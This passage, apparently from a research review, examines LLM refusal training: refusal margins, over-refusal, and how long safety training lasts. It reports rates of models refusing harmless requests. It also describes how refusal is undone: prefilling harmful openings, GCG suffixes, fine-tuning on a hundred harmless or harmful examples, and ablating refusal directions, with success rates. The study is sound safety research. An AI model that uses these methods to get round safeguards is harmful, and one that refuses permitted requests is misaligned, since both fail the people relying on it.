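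Razin and colleagues had two models each answer harmful prompts twice and used the better answer as the preferred one. On more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

Neither model was near the ceiling, but pairs of two refusals become more common as a model approaches it. If a model refuses with probability 0.999, 99.8% of the pairs it generates will be two refusals. More rounds of DPO on a model's own answers could therefore weaken refusal, while pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer from another source can strengthen it. Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers had the least similar internal representations. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it.

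Longer training can make displacement worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise online posts for four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later epoch. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, but 34.7% after four. With a loss designed to resist displacement, the figure after four epochs was 51.0%.

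A fall in the probability of the preferred answers isn't always a bad sign. In earlier summarisation experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality first improved as this probability fell, and then declined. With loose limits on how far the model could move from its reference, quality often peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. Researchers are still working on displacement, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links it to pairs whose answers are too similar.

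### Whether over-refusal is a necessary price

The main reply to this view is that over-refusal comes from gaps in the training data. If so, longer training needn't cause it, as long as the data include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

The similarity of training examples seems to matter more than their quantity. Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama model on refusals together with either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or 248 harmless examples built from their rewrites. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

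| Harmless data in the mix | Harmless look-alikes refused | School maths problems refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 ordinary instructions | 96% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 56% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The training method also affected what the model refused. After reinforcement learning with the ordinary instructions, it refused 67% of the look-alikes but none of the maths problems.

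The matched examples raised the attack success rate, and the model still refused over half of the look-alikes. Chen and colleagues found a better balance between safety and answering look-alikes in two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They fine-tuned each for five epochs on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless look-alikes. The 7B model went from answering 26% of a hard set of look-alikes to answering 66%, and the 13B model went from 20% to 59%. Both models' scores on two safety benchmarks stayed within about two points of their starting values. A third model, Gemma-7B-it, improved on some sets of look-alikes but got slightly worse on the hard one.

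A model can also become more resistant to attack without refusing more harmless requests. *DOG-DPO* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded less often after DPO, and it uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts to rule out a general rise in refusals as the explanation.

If the training data include harmless look-alikes, longer training might reduce over-refusal. Under SFT, an example's effect on the model is roughly proportional to the model's remaining error on it. Suppose a model refuses 10,000 harmful prompts with probability 0.999 but also wrongly refuses ten harmless look-alikes with probability 0.9. The harmful prompts then make a combined contribution of about 10 towards refusal, and the look-alikes contribute about 9 against it. Once the model refuses the harmful prompts with probability 0.9999, their contribution falls to about 1, and the look-alikes have the larger effect on further learning.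 The model might memorise ten examples, so a broader set would be more likely to teach the distinction. Checkpoints from real training runs show that over-refusal can be worst early on. One adversarial training run began by refusing everything, and in another run over-refusal fell with more epochs.

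## Does a larger margin make refusal harder to undo?

If the refusal margin keeps growing after a model refuses every harmful test prompt, chance failures become rarer. But developers worry more about people who try to undo refusal by altering a prompt or fine-tuning the model again. The max-margin view describes a useful gain in strength only if a larger margin also makes these attacks harder. Most of the evidence comes from safety-trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it compares different prompts or different models rather than checkpoints from one long training run.

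### Altered prompts

The five-token margin that Park and colleagues measured ranked successful jailbreaks above failed ones 77% of the time. Across the same 720 attempts, the figure was 68% for the margin before the model had written anything and 78% for the point at which refusal tokens first took the lead. A simple check for refusal keywords reached 75%, so the logits added little to this.

These overall figures combine models with very different results. Against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of text to the prompt, the measures were 92% to 99% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, though only five of the 60 attacks on it succeeded. For Qwen2.5-7B, they were barely better than guessing.

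Average margins can even rank attacks in the wrong order of effectiveness. On Mistral-7B, compliance tokens led by 4.5 nats before the answer began under a multi-turn attack, and by 3.0 nats under a template attack that wraps the request in fiction, but the multi-turn attack succeeded 5% of the time and the template attack 80%. Compliance tokens led on average for every model and attack, even where 95% of attempts failed, so a margin of zero doesn't mark the boundary between refusing and complying.

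Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, found that the refusal rate rose steadily with the first-token gap between the strongest refusal and compliance tokens, from 0% at negative gaps to 94% at gaps above 20 nats. If the model were choosing between only those two tokens, a gap of 20 nats would mean it picked the compliance token about once in 500 million tries. A large first-token margin therefore predicts refusal, but greatly overstates how reliable the whole answer is.

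The two results also may not apply to longer training, because both compare prompts within finished models. A prompt may have a large margin because the request is blatantly harmful and hard to disguise. Training that raised the margin on a subtler request wouldn't necessarily make that request equally hard to disguise.

### Why the first token can mislead

Prefilling attacks, which supply the start of the model's answer, bypass the first-token margin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Without prefilling, the model gave no harmful answers to 330 harmful prompts, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and given 40 tokens, 57% of the time.

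Suppose a model's first-token margin is 11.5 nats, but once a harmful answer is 20 tokens long, the model is as likely to continue it as to break it off, so the margin at that point is zero. Given only a plain prompt, the model would produce such an answer about once in 200,000 attempts, so a test of plain prompts would almost never reveal the weakness. Given the 20 tokens as well, it would continue the harmful answer half the time. Doubling the first-token margin would make failures on plain prompts far rarer but would not change the failure rate when the 20 tokens are supplied.

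Qi and colleagues found that safety training had changed the model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens. They suggest this is an easy shortcut, because even a model without safety training tends to finish a refusal once it has begun one. The base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore produce a low rate of harmful answers just by making such openings likely.

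*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful prompts, the divergence between the safety-trained model and the original was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later. The paper's preprint, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens because these affect every later prediction, while later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradients.

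More training on the same refusals would probably not teach a model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. Ordinary SFT data contain no harmful openings to recover from, and a model at the ceiling hardly ever produces them during reinforcement learning. So training past the ceiling would mostly widen a margin that is already wide.

A larger margin seems to make refusal harder to undo when it extends through the answer. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of tokens that the original model favoured more than the safety-trained one did, which exaggerated part of the change made by safety training. Attacks that supplied the first four tokens of the answer then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. Scores on most general tests changed by only a point or two, but those tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

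Like Zhao and colleagues, Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse after harmful openings, and they got a similar result. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful prompts mixed with ordinary instructions. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of the answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of GCG, an attack absent from the training data, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of prompts and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. But fine-tuning on harmful answers still undid the model's refusals, so resistance to altered openings didn't carry over to changes in the weights.

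A margin measured inside a model can be misleading too, especially if training aims to increase it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments with probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. When researchers trained a model to move its activity to the harmless side of a fixed probe's boundary, the activity moved but the model still gave harmful answers. Harmful answers became much less common when they kept updating the probe during training.

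### A hundred harmless examples

Fine-tuning can undo refusal even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO until its attack success rate on a standard set of harmful prompts was 0%. They then fine-tuned it on general instructions. After 100 examples, the attack success rate was 66.96%, and after 5,000 it was 67.88%.

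With the full fine-tuning settings, 100 examples amount to only 25 updates and 5,000 examples to 1,250, so nearly all the damage to refusal came within the first 25 updates. A comparison made after 100 examples cannot show how long each model kept refusing, because refusal has already collapsed by then.

The fine-tuning was fairly aggressive, with a learning rate 50 times the one used for DPO. In the same study, fine-tuning on 100 examples cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. This loss of general ability can't fully explain the rise in attack success, though, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less than five points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

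Guo and colleagues looked at the refusal margin layer by layer in a model given extra safety training by SFT. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, the logits for refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but those for compliance tokens rose higher. They argue that the model still recognised harmful requests but no longer connected them to refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to return attack success to 0%, which also suggests that much of the earlier learning had survived.

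Some of their other evidence is weaker. Copying the final layer's activity from the model before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the margin, but a figure near 100% was to be expected because the first token is computed almost directly from that activity. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals, but Qi and colleagues showed that a model with no safety training responds to such an opening in much the same way.

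Guo and colleagues also found that refusal looked very stable before it collapsed. Safety training had cut its sharpness, roughly how much a small change in the weights can alter the probability of a refusal, about a hundredfold in most layers. A growing margin would by itself produce such a drop. When the probability of refusing rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gradient of its logarithm shrinks about tenfold, so the squared gradient, on which sharpness is based, shrinks about a hundredfold. But the margin grows by only 2.4 nats, and each update may still remove as many nats as before.

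### The margin falls as refusal fails

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin while fine-tuning undid refusal, scoring it as the logit for "I", which usually opens a refusal, minus the logit for "Sure". In each of three models, the score began to fall as attack success began to rise. The logit for "Sure" rose even when every harmful training answer began "I can help with this", so the change in score didn't just reflect the wording of the new answers.

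This shows that the margin and refusal decline together, but not that refusal lasts longer in a model with a larger margin. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both started with "I" as the most likely first token on every harmful test prompt. "Sure" replaced it after about 20 to 25 steps in Llama-2 and 10 to 15 in Llama-3.1. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 85%, and its refusal lasted about as long as Llama-3.1's. Llama-2 may have started with a larger margin than Llama-3.1 or lost its margin more slowly, and the starting percentages don't show which.

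### Margin divided by loss per step

A simple model separates these possibilities. If the refusal margin on a prompt is $m_0$ when fine-tuning begins and each step removes $r$ nats, the model starts to favour compliance after about

$$N = \frac{m_0}{r}$$

steps. A larger margin buys proportionally more steps if $r$ stays the same.

That is roughly what happens when someone trains the model directly on harmful answers. The gradient towards compliance is proportional to the probability of refusing, which is close to 1 at any large margin. In the earlier one-example gradient descent case, with a step size of 1, each step removes nearly one nat from the margin until the margin gets small.

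| Steps of safety training | Refusal margin (nats) | Steps to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 15 |

Doubling the margin nearly doubles the amount of training needed to undo refusal, but it takes a thousand times as much safety training. Each step of safety training has less effect as the model's refusal gets stronger, while training the model to comply starts at almost full strength. Adam with a constant learning rate would build the margin faster, though the larger margin might still add few steps to the training needed to undo refusal.

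Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In log-odds, the rate rose by about 2.9 nats over the first two steps, or 1.5 per step. At that rate, another 2.3 nats of margin would delay the collapse of refusal by one or two steps. This is only a rough estimate, because a success rate across many prompts is not the same as the margin on one of them.

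A larger margin does not make refusal harder to undo if it comes only from scaling up the logits. The margin can be written as $m = sa$, where $s$ is the scale and $a$ is the margin before scaling. If fine-tuning reduces $a$ by $d$ per step, the margin falls by $sd$ per step and reaches zero after $sa/(sd) = a/d$ steps, regardless of the scale. Growth in a suitable normalised margin could still help, since that would increase $a$ itself.

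The gain is also less than proportional if fine-tuning removes a fixed share of the margin at each step. At 10% per step, a margin of 6.9 nats takes about 18 steps to fall to 1 nat, and doubling the margin to 13.8 nats raises that to about 25 steps.

With harmless fine-tuning, by contrast, extra margin could preserve refusal. The training examples don't ask for harmful answers, so they reduce the refusal margin only as a side effect, and their gradients shrink as the model learns them. If the total side effect were 5 nats, the model would stop refusing a prompt with a margin of 4 but keep refusing one with a margin of 6, however long the fine-tuning lasted. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, the side effect evidently exceeded the margin on most prompts.

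The amount of margin lost per fine-tuning step can vary a lot even when the starting margin is the same. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss function to strongly limit changes to the first five tokens of the answer. After training on the same harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 4.6% with the modified loss function and 88.9% without it. Both runs began with the same model, so the starting margin can't explain the difference.

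LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, had a similar effect in Guo and colleagues' study. In a version of Llama-3.1 with a little extra safety training, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success to 85.7%, while LoRA raised it to only 24.5%. Attack success with LoRA reached 58.8% after 5,000 examples, so LoRA delayed much of the damage but did not prevent it.

### More safety training before the undoing

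The most direct test would be to save checkpoints at different points past the ceiling and measure how much further training it takes to undo refusal in each. Guo and colleagues came fairly close to this by giving the same models different amounts of extra safety training. They trained one version of each model on 256 safety examples and another on about 10,000, both for five epochs, which at their batch size is roughly 65 and 2,500 updates. Both versions then had a 0% attack success rate. Next, they trained each version on 100 harmless examples from one of two instruction datasets, Alpaca or Dolly.

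| Model and later data | No extra safety training | 256 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The versions trained on 10,000 examples did better than those trained on 256 in all four comparisons, although both had reached the refusal ceiling. The difference was 26 points in one comparison and 5 to 12 in the others. In another set of runs with Llama and Alpaca, the figures were 83.0% and 63.4%, so the largest difference probably isn't due to chance. The smallest difference might be.

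This is some evidence that more safety training past the ceiling can make refusal harder to undo. It doesn't isolate the effect of longer training, because the larger dataset also contained many more harmful prompts and possibly different kinds. The tests also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so part of the benefit may have come from a general increase in refusals.

A model's failure rate before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to how durable its refusal is. The smaller dose of safety training cut failures on the test prompts from 6% or 7% to 0%, but after harmless fine-tuning, all four models that received it did worse than models that hadn't.

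In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Llama-2-7B, an older model, with 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples and another with about 7,700. The two versions already differed before fine-tuning, giving harmful answers 21.7% and 3.3% of the time. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rates were 56.3% and 32.3%, and after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, they were 76.3% and 64.0%.

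The version with more safety data kept a larger refusal margin, but its lead shrank from about 2.1 nats in log-odds at the start to 1.0 after Alpaca and 0.6 after the harmful examples. This fits better if models with larger margins lose more margin per step than if every model loses a constant amount, although both models may have been approaching the same limit.

Hsiung and colleagues also built two safety sets of 5,000 examples, one similar to Alpaca and one dissimilar. The resulting models started at almost the same harmful rate, 7.0% with the similar set and 6.7% with the dissimilar one. After training on Alpaca, the rates rose to 44.7% and 39.7%, respectively. The amount of later training needed to undo a model's refusal therefore depends partly on how closely the new data resemble the safety data.

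### Which refusals last

The wording of refusals may affect how long they last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compares stock refusals with answers that explain why a particular request is harmful. Models learned to reproduce a stock refusal almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. In Llama-3-8B, the output-layer gradient was about eight times as large for the stock refusal as for the explanations. Zhang and colleagues argue that models can lose stock refusals as easily as they learn them, because the answer has little connection to the request.

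If so, a margin that grows quickly during training does not guarantee durable refusal. To compare how well models retain refusal, three were trained on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 ordinary prompts, then on another 10,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after the second stage.

| Model | Stock refusals | Specific explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
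| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

All three models ended up safer with explanations than with stock refusals, but they had also started safer. In log-odds, Mistral-7B lost about 3.0 nats with either kind of answer, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.1 with stock refusals and 1.3 with explanations. Only Llama-3-8B clearly lost less with explanations, 1.0 nats compared with 1.7 for stock refusals. For the other two models, the benefit seems to come more from starting safer than from losing less, which slightly favours the idea that a larger margin helps.

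None of those models was near the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO, after which its harmful rate was 0.06% with standard preference pairs and 0.19% with pairs chosen to favour natural, helpful answers. Further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised these rates to 75.4% and 71.3%, so the model with the slightly worse starting score ended up slightly safer.

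## What checkpoints after the ceiling show

Comparing finished models, as Guo and colleagues did, makes it hard to separate the effect of longer training from the effect of different data. Comparing checkpoints from a single run can separate them if the data stay the same. Ideally, researchers would continue ordinary refusal training well past the ceiling and measure the refusal margin, resistance to attack and over-refusal at each checkpoint. The published runs all differ from this in some way. Most use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and mix refusal training with other kinds of training.

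### Ten epochs of extra safety training

Zhao and colleagues saved checkpoints over ten epochs while comparing their DOOR loss with SFT and DPO. They started from safety-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Their own safety data contained only 400 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They added 400 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful, and weighted the loss on these four times as heavily as the safety loss.

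In Gemma, most of the gain in resistance to prefilling attacks came in the first epoch, and later epochs added little. Most methods reached their best balance of resistance and general ability within three epochs. DPO reduced general ability the most. Its final score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 47.8%, compared with 51.3% for SFT and 53.6% for the original model.

The later gains may have been small because the model had almost stopped learning, or because the test had little left to measure. Prefilling attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time against the original Gemma and 1.0% of the time after SFT. Halving a 1.0% rate lowers it by only half a percentage point, although it adds about 0.7 nats to the log-odds of resisting. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded 35% to 53% of the time after training, depending on the method, so tracking these attacks over the ten epochs would have been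 more informative.

Over-refusal did not rise with further training, and often fell. The best combination of high resistance and low over-refusal usually came at the end of the run. With W-DOOR, the variant that gives extra weight to key refusal words, over-refusal and attack success fell together. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra training can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. These results are evidence that longer training does not have to make refusal broader, although the heavy weight on ordinary instructions probably helped keep over-refusal low.

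The over-refusal figures may include refusals of unsafe prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe their test as 350 safe prompts from XSTest, but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, and its other 200 are unsafe. The original Gemma refused 42% of the 350, which would be less surprising if about 100 of them were unsafe. In that case, part of the later fall in refusals might come from the model complying with more harmful requests.

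Zhao and colleagues also found a link between resistance and how much training had changed the model's token predictions, measured as the KL divergence between the trained and original models' predictions on the training data. SFT with harmful openings changed the predictions more than DPO did, and the change extended further into the answer. W-DOOR produced the largest change and the lowest prefilling success rate. But this link comes from comparing different methods rather than successive epochs, and W-DOOR trains a model to refuse after harmful openings, which could both change its predictions and make it resistant. The result therefore doesn't show that a model gains resistance as further training moves it away from the original.

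Other researchers varied the amount of training without following one run over time. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), more computation during SFT did not improve the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, and the learning rate mattered more. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes DPO with increasing numbers of unsafe prompts. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate on harmless prompts that look toxic rose sharply after 2,000 training examples and passed 20% near 4,000. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is about the same size, showed no such rise even with the largest training sets.

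### A run that began by refusing everything

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, through 500 steps of adversarial training, which attacks the model and trains it to resist. The method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 harmful prompts with attack strings attached. At each step it picks eight prompts, improves their strings with five rounds of the GCG attack and trains the model to refuse them. It also trains the model on ordinary chat.

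The table shows how the model changed. Lan and colleagues generated the fixed set of GCG attacks once and replayed it on every checkpoint. For the next two columns, they built new attacks against each checkpoint with GCG and with AutoDAN, which produces more natural-sounding text. The last column gives the share of 60 harmless prompts that got an at least partly useful answer, as judged by annotators who didn't know which checkpoint had written it.

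| Step | Fixed attacks succeed | New GCG attacks succeed | New AutoDAN attacks succeed | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | – | – | 100% | – |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% |

At step 50 the model refused every prompt, including all 60 harmless ones, so it looked perfectly secure. It became useful again only as attacks began to work. Testing with only the fixed attacks would have missed much of this increase in vulnerability. At step 250 they succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for new GCG attacks.

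The loss function suggests why resistance declined. It has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{chat}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{toward}}.$$

The "away" part makes harmful tokens less likely, but it switches off for any token whose probability is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. The "toward" part makes a refusal more likely, and its effect shrinks with $1-p$, as in SFT. When the model refuses every attack in the pool, both parts barely change it, but the chat loss is large for a model that refuses everything. So chat training was probably the strongest influence from step 50 onwards, and it seems to have restored harmful answers along with harmless ones.

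The attacks in the pool evidently didn't find enough of these new failures to restore the pressure to refuse, perhaps because the attacks were too weak. R2D2 picks eight of 180 prompts at each step, so a given prompt gets its five rounds of GCG only once every 22 steps on average. The learning rate was also falling towards zero, so updates late in the run could correct less. This explanation comes from the training settings, and nobody has tested it by removing the chat loss.

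Lan and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral-7B on the chat data alone. At the tested checkpoints, the fixed attacks succeeded against it 50% to 64% of the time, so R2D2 still left the model more resistant than chat training did. But the chat-only run had no dedicated refusal data, so the comparison can't show what further ordinary refusal training would do.

### The refusal direction changes layers

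Lan and colleagues also looked for the internal direction that best controlled refusal at each checkpoint. To get each candidate, they subtracted the model's average activity on safe prompts from its average activity on harmful ones, at one layer and one position in the prompt. They excluded candidates whose removal changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much. They scored the rest on whether adding the direction made activity on safe prompts look more like refusal, and whether removing it made activity on harmful prompts look more like compliance.

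The best direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, but in layer 0, the first layer, at steps 250 and 500. Its total score fell from 1.84 at step 100 to 1.13 at step 250, and the part measuring movement towards refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20. The mechanism did not necessarily move, because late-layer directions could still separate harmful prompts from safe ones, but removing them disturbed the model's behaviour on safe prompts more than before.

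Removing a refusal direction normally makes a model comply, but removing the new early-layer direction at step 500 cut the success of the fixed attacks from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%. When Lan and colleagues removed the three main directions at that layer, the attacks never succeeded, but the model refused 96.8% of safe prompts. The early-layer direction may have suppressed refusal rather than produced it.

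This is some evidence that a safety-trained model can reorganise internally after its refusal rate reaches 100%. But under the late-reorganisation hypothesis, the new mechanism should resist attacks better, and here resistance fell. The best direction also moved to an early layer by step 50 in the run with chat data alone, while the model remained easy to attack, so such a move does not by itself indicate stronger refusal, or even safety training.

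### Why drift does not show strengthening

A model's internal mechanism for refusal can change without making refusal stronger. If one neuron contributes six nats to the refusal margin and another contributes four, training could swap their contributions and leave the margin at ten. A larger change is not, on its own, better evidence that refusal has strengthened. In Lan and colleagues' chat-only run, the main candidate directions had rotated by up to 53° by step 500, compared with 43° under R2D2, yet the chat-only model was much easier to attack.

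Refusal can also become more fragile when the refusal direction changes little. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. All three refused nearly every test prompt, and their refusal directions were closely aligned. But removing the refusal direction suppressed refusal much more in the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints than in the SFT checkpoint.

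In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual neurons instead of directions. They looked for "refusal circuits", small sets of neurons that can produce refusals without the rest. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and learns which neurons to select, so that the model refuses harmful prompts when it uses only the selected neurons and complies when it uses only the others. In Llama-3-8B before any safety training, a circuit with 0.74% of the candidate neurons refused all 50 harmful test prompts, whereas the whole model refused about half. The search did not require the circuit to answer harmless prompts, so the circuit may not reliably distinguish them from harmful ones.

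Yu and colleagues then safety-trained the model with SFT and searched again at successive checkpoints. They measured overlap as the number of neurons that two circuits share, divided by the number in either. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints, and the overlap with the circuit from before safety training fell to about 60%.

Independent searches at the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average, compared with the 0.4% expected from two random sets of this size. At 26% overlap, two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. A model can evidently produce refusals with several different sets of neurons. Circuits from neighbouring checkpoints probably overlapped more because each search began with the circuit from the previous checkpoint.

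The fall in overlap to 78% therefore reflects both changes in the model and changes introduced by the search. Repeating the search from the previous circuit, with the model's weights unchanged, would help separate the two. If the overlap were again about 78%, the measured drift would be little evidence that training had changed the circuit.

Yu and colleagues followed only the early part of safety training and did not pair the circuits at each checkpoint with a refusal rate. In the same study, Llama-3-8B still had an attack success rate of 17% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after ordinary SFT, so the tracked run may never have reached the ceiling. Even if it did, the overlap figures would not show whether the refusal margin had grown.

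### Released stages of open models

Some developers release checkpoints from each stage of training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The main ones come from Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and Think, which reasons before answering. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often another model judged their answers to harmful prompts to be unsafe.

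| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced nearly all of the improvement. DPO then made both models less safe, and reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench. The final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as its SFT checkpoint did. The later stages used different data and had different goals, so these results show that some further training can weaken refusal, but not that more refusal training would.

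By contrast, refusal of sensitive but harmless questions rose. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026), models answered survey questions on topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance. OLMo 3 32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it gave, measured against real survey results, rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. In the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families, the gap between refusal rates for sensitive and benign questions grew at each stage.

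These results fit the view that refusal becomes broader rather than stronger. But the detailed figures come from models of different sizes, and the survey questions are a narrow test. The extra refusals could also come from something in the DPO or reinforcement learning data rather than from training past the ceiling.

Checkpoints with similar refusal rates can also respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B model on different text for the final 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on web pages and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with critiques and safer revisions. After identical SFT, their refusal rates were within about a point of each other. Identical DPO on general preference data then reduced refusal by 32.2 points in the copy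 trained on web pages and 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. Safety text helped only when it came last. However, the study varied the text used before SFT, not the length of safety training.

### What each run had left to learn

After refusal saturates, the effect of further training depends on which parts of the loss can still change the model. The runs differ in which parts can, and in whether refusal rates on harmful prompts had really reached the ceiling.

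| Run | What had saturated | What training continued | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ten epochs | Resistance to prefilling, nearly | Safety loss, plus ordinary instructions at four times the weight | Learning mostly stops |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training | Refusal of all prompts, including harmless ones | Chat loss, plus shrinking losses on attacks | None clearly |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal circuits | Possibly nothing | SFT on refusals | None |
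| OLMo 3, released stages | Refusal after SFT, nearly | DPO and reinforcement learning on other data | Partly the view that refusal gets broader |

The Gemma run fits the idea that learning stops, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives. Max-margin bias predicts that the margin on plain prompts grows slowly, and success rates already near zero would barely change as it did. Ten epochs is also far fewer than the thousands of passes some small networks needed to become robust.

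The Mistral run is harder to explain with any of the four views. Refusal was broadest at the start, then narrowed and weakened. A growing margin on attacks in the training pool could not by itself explain why new attacks succeeded more often. But the chat loss was also training the model towards answering, so the run doesn't test what refusal training would do alone.

### Differences between runs by chance

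Lan and colleagues followed one R2D2 run with one random seed (the number that sets random choices such as the order of the data). The rise from 0% to 61.3% is too large to dismiss as noise in the test, but a model trained with another seed might have refused everything for longer or recovered sooner.

Smaller differences are less reliable. Yu and colleagues repeated some of their safety training with four seeds for each of three models and two methods, and the standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 2.4 to 7.0 points. The Instruct model's rise from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is much smaller than that, about four more unsafe answers on roughly 450 prompts.

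Chance also affects which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the results of post-training OLMo 2 1B several times from the same starting model. The model's vulnerability to each prompt correlated at 0.933 between two seeds, but at only 0.811 between one of these runs and the version that the developer, Ai2, had released using the same recipe. If two checkpoints from a training run differ no more than two seeds do, a jailbreak that works on the earlier checkpoint but fails on the later one is weak evidence that refusal has strengthened.

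## Measurements that still move when the refusal rate does not

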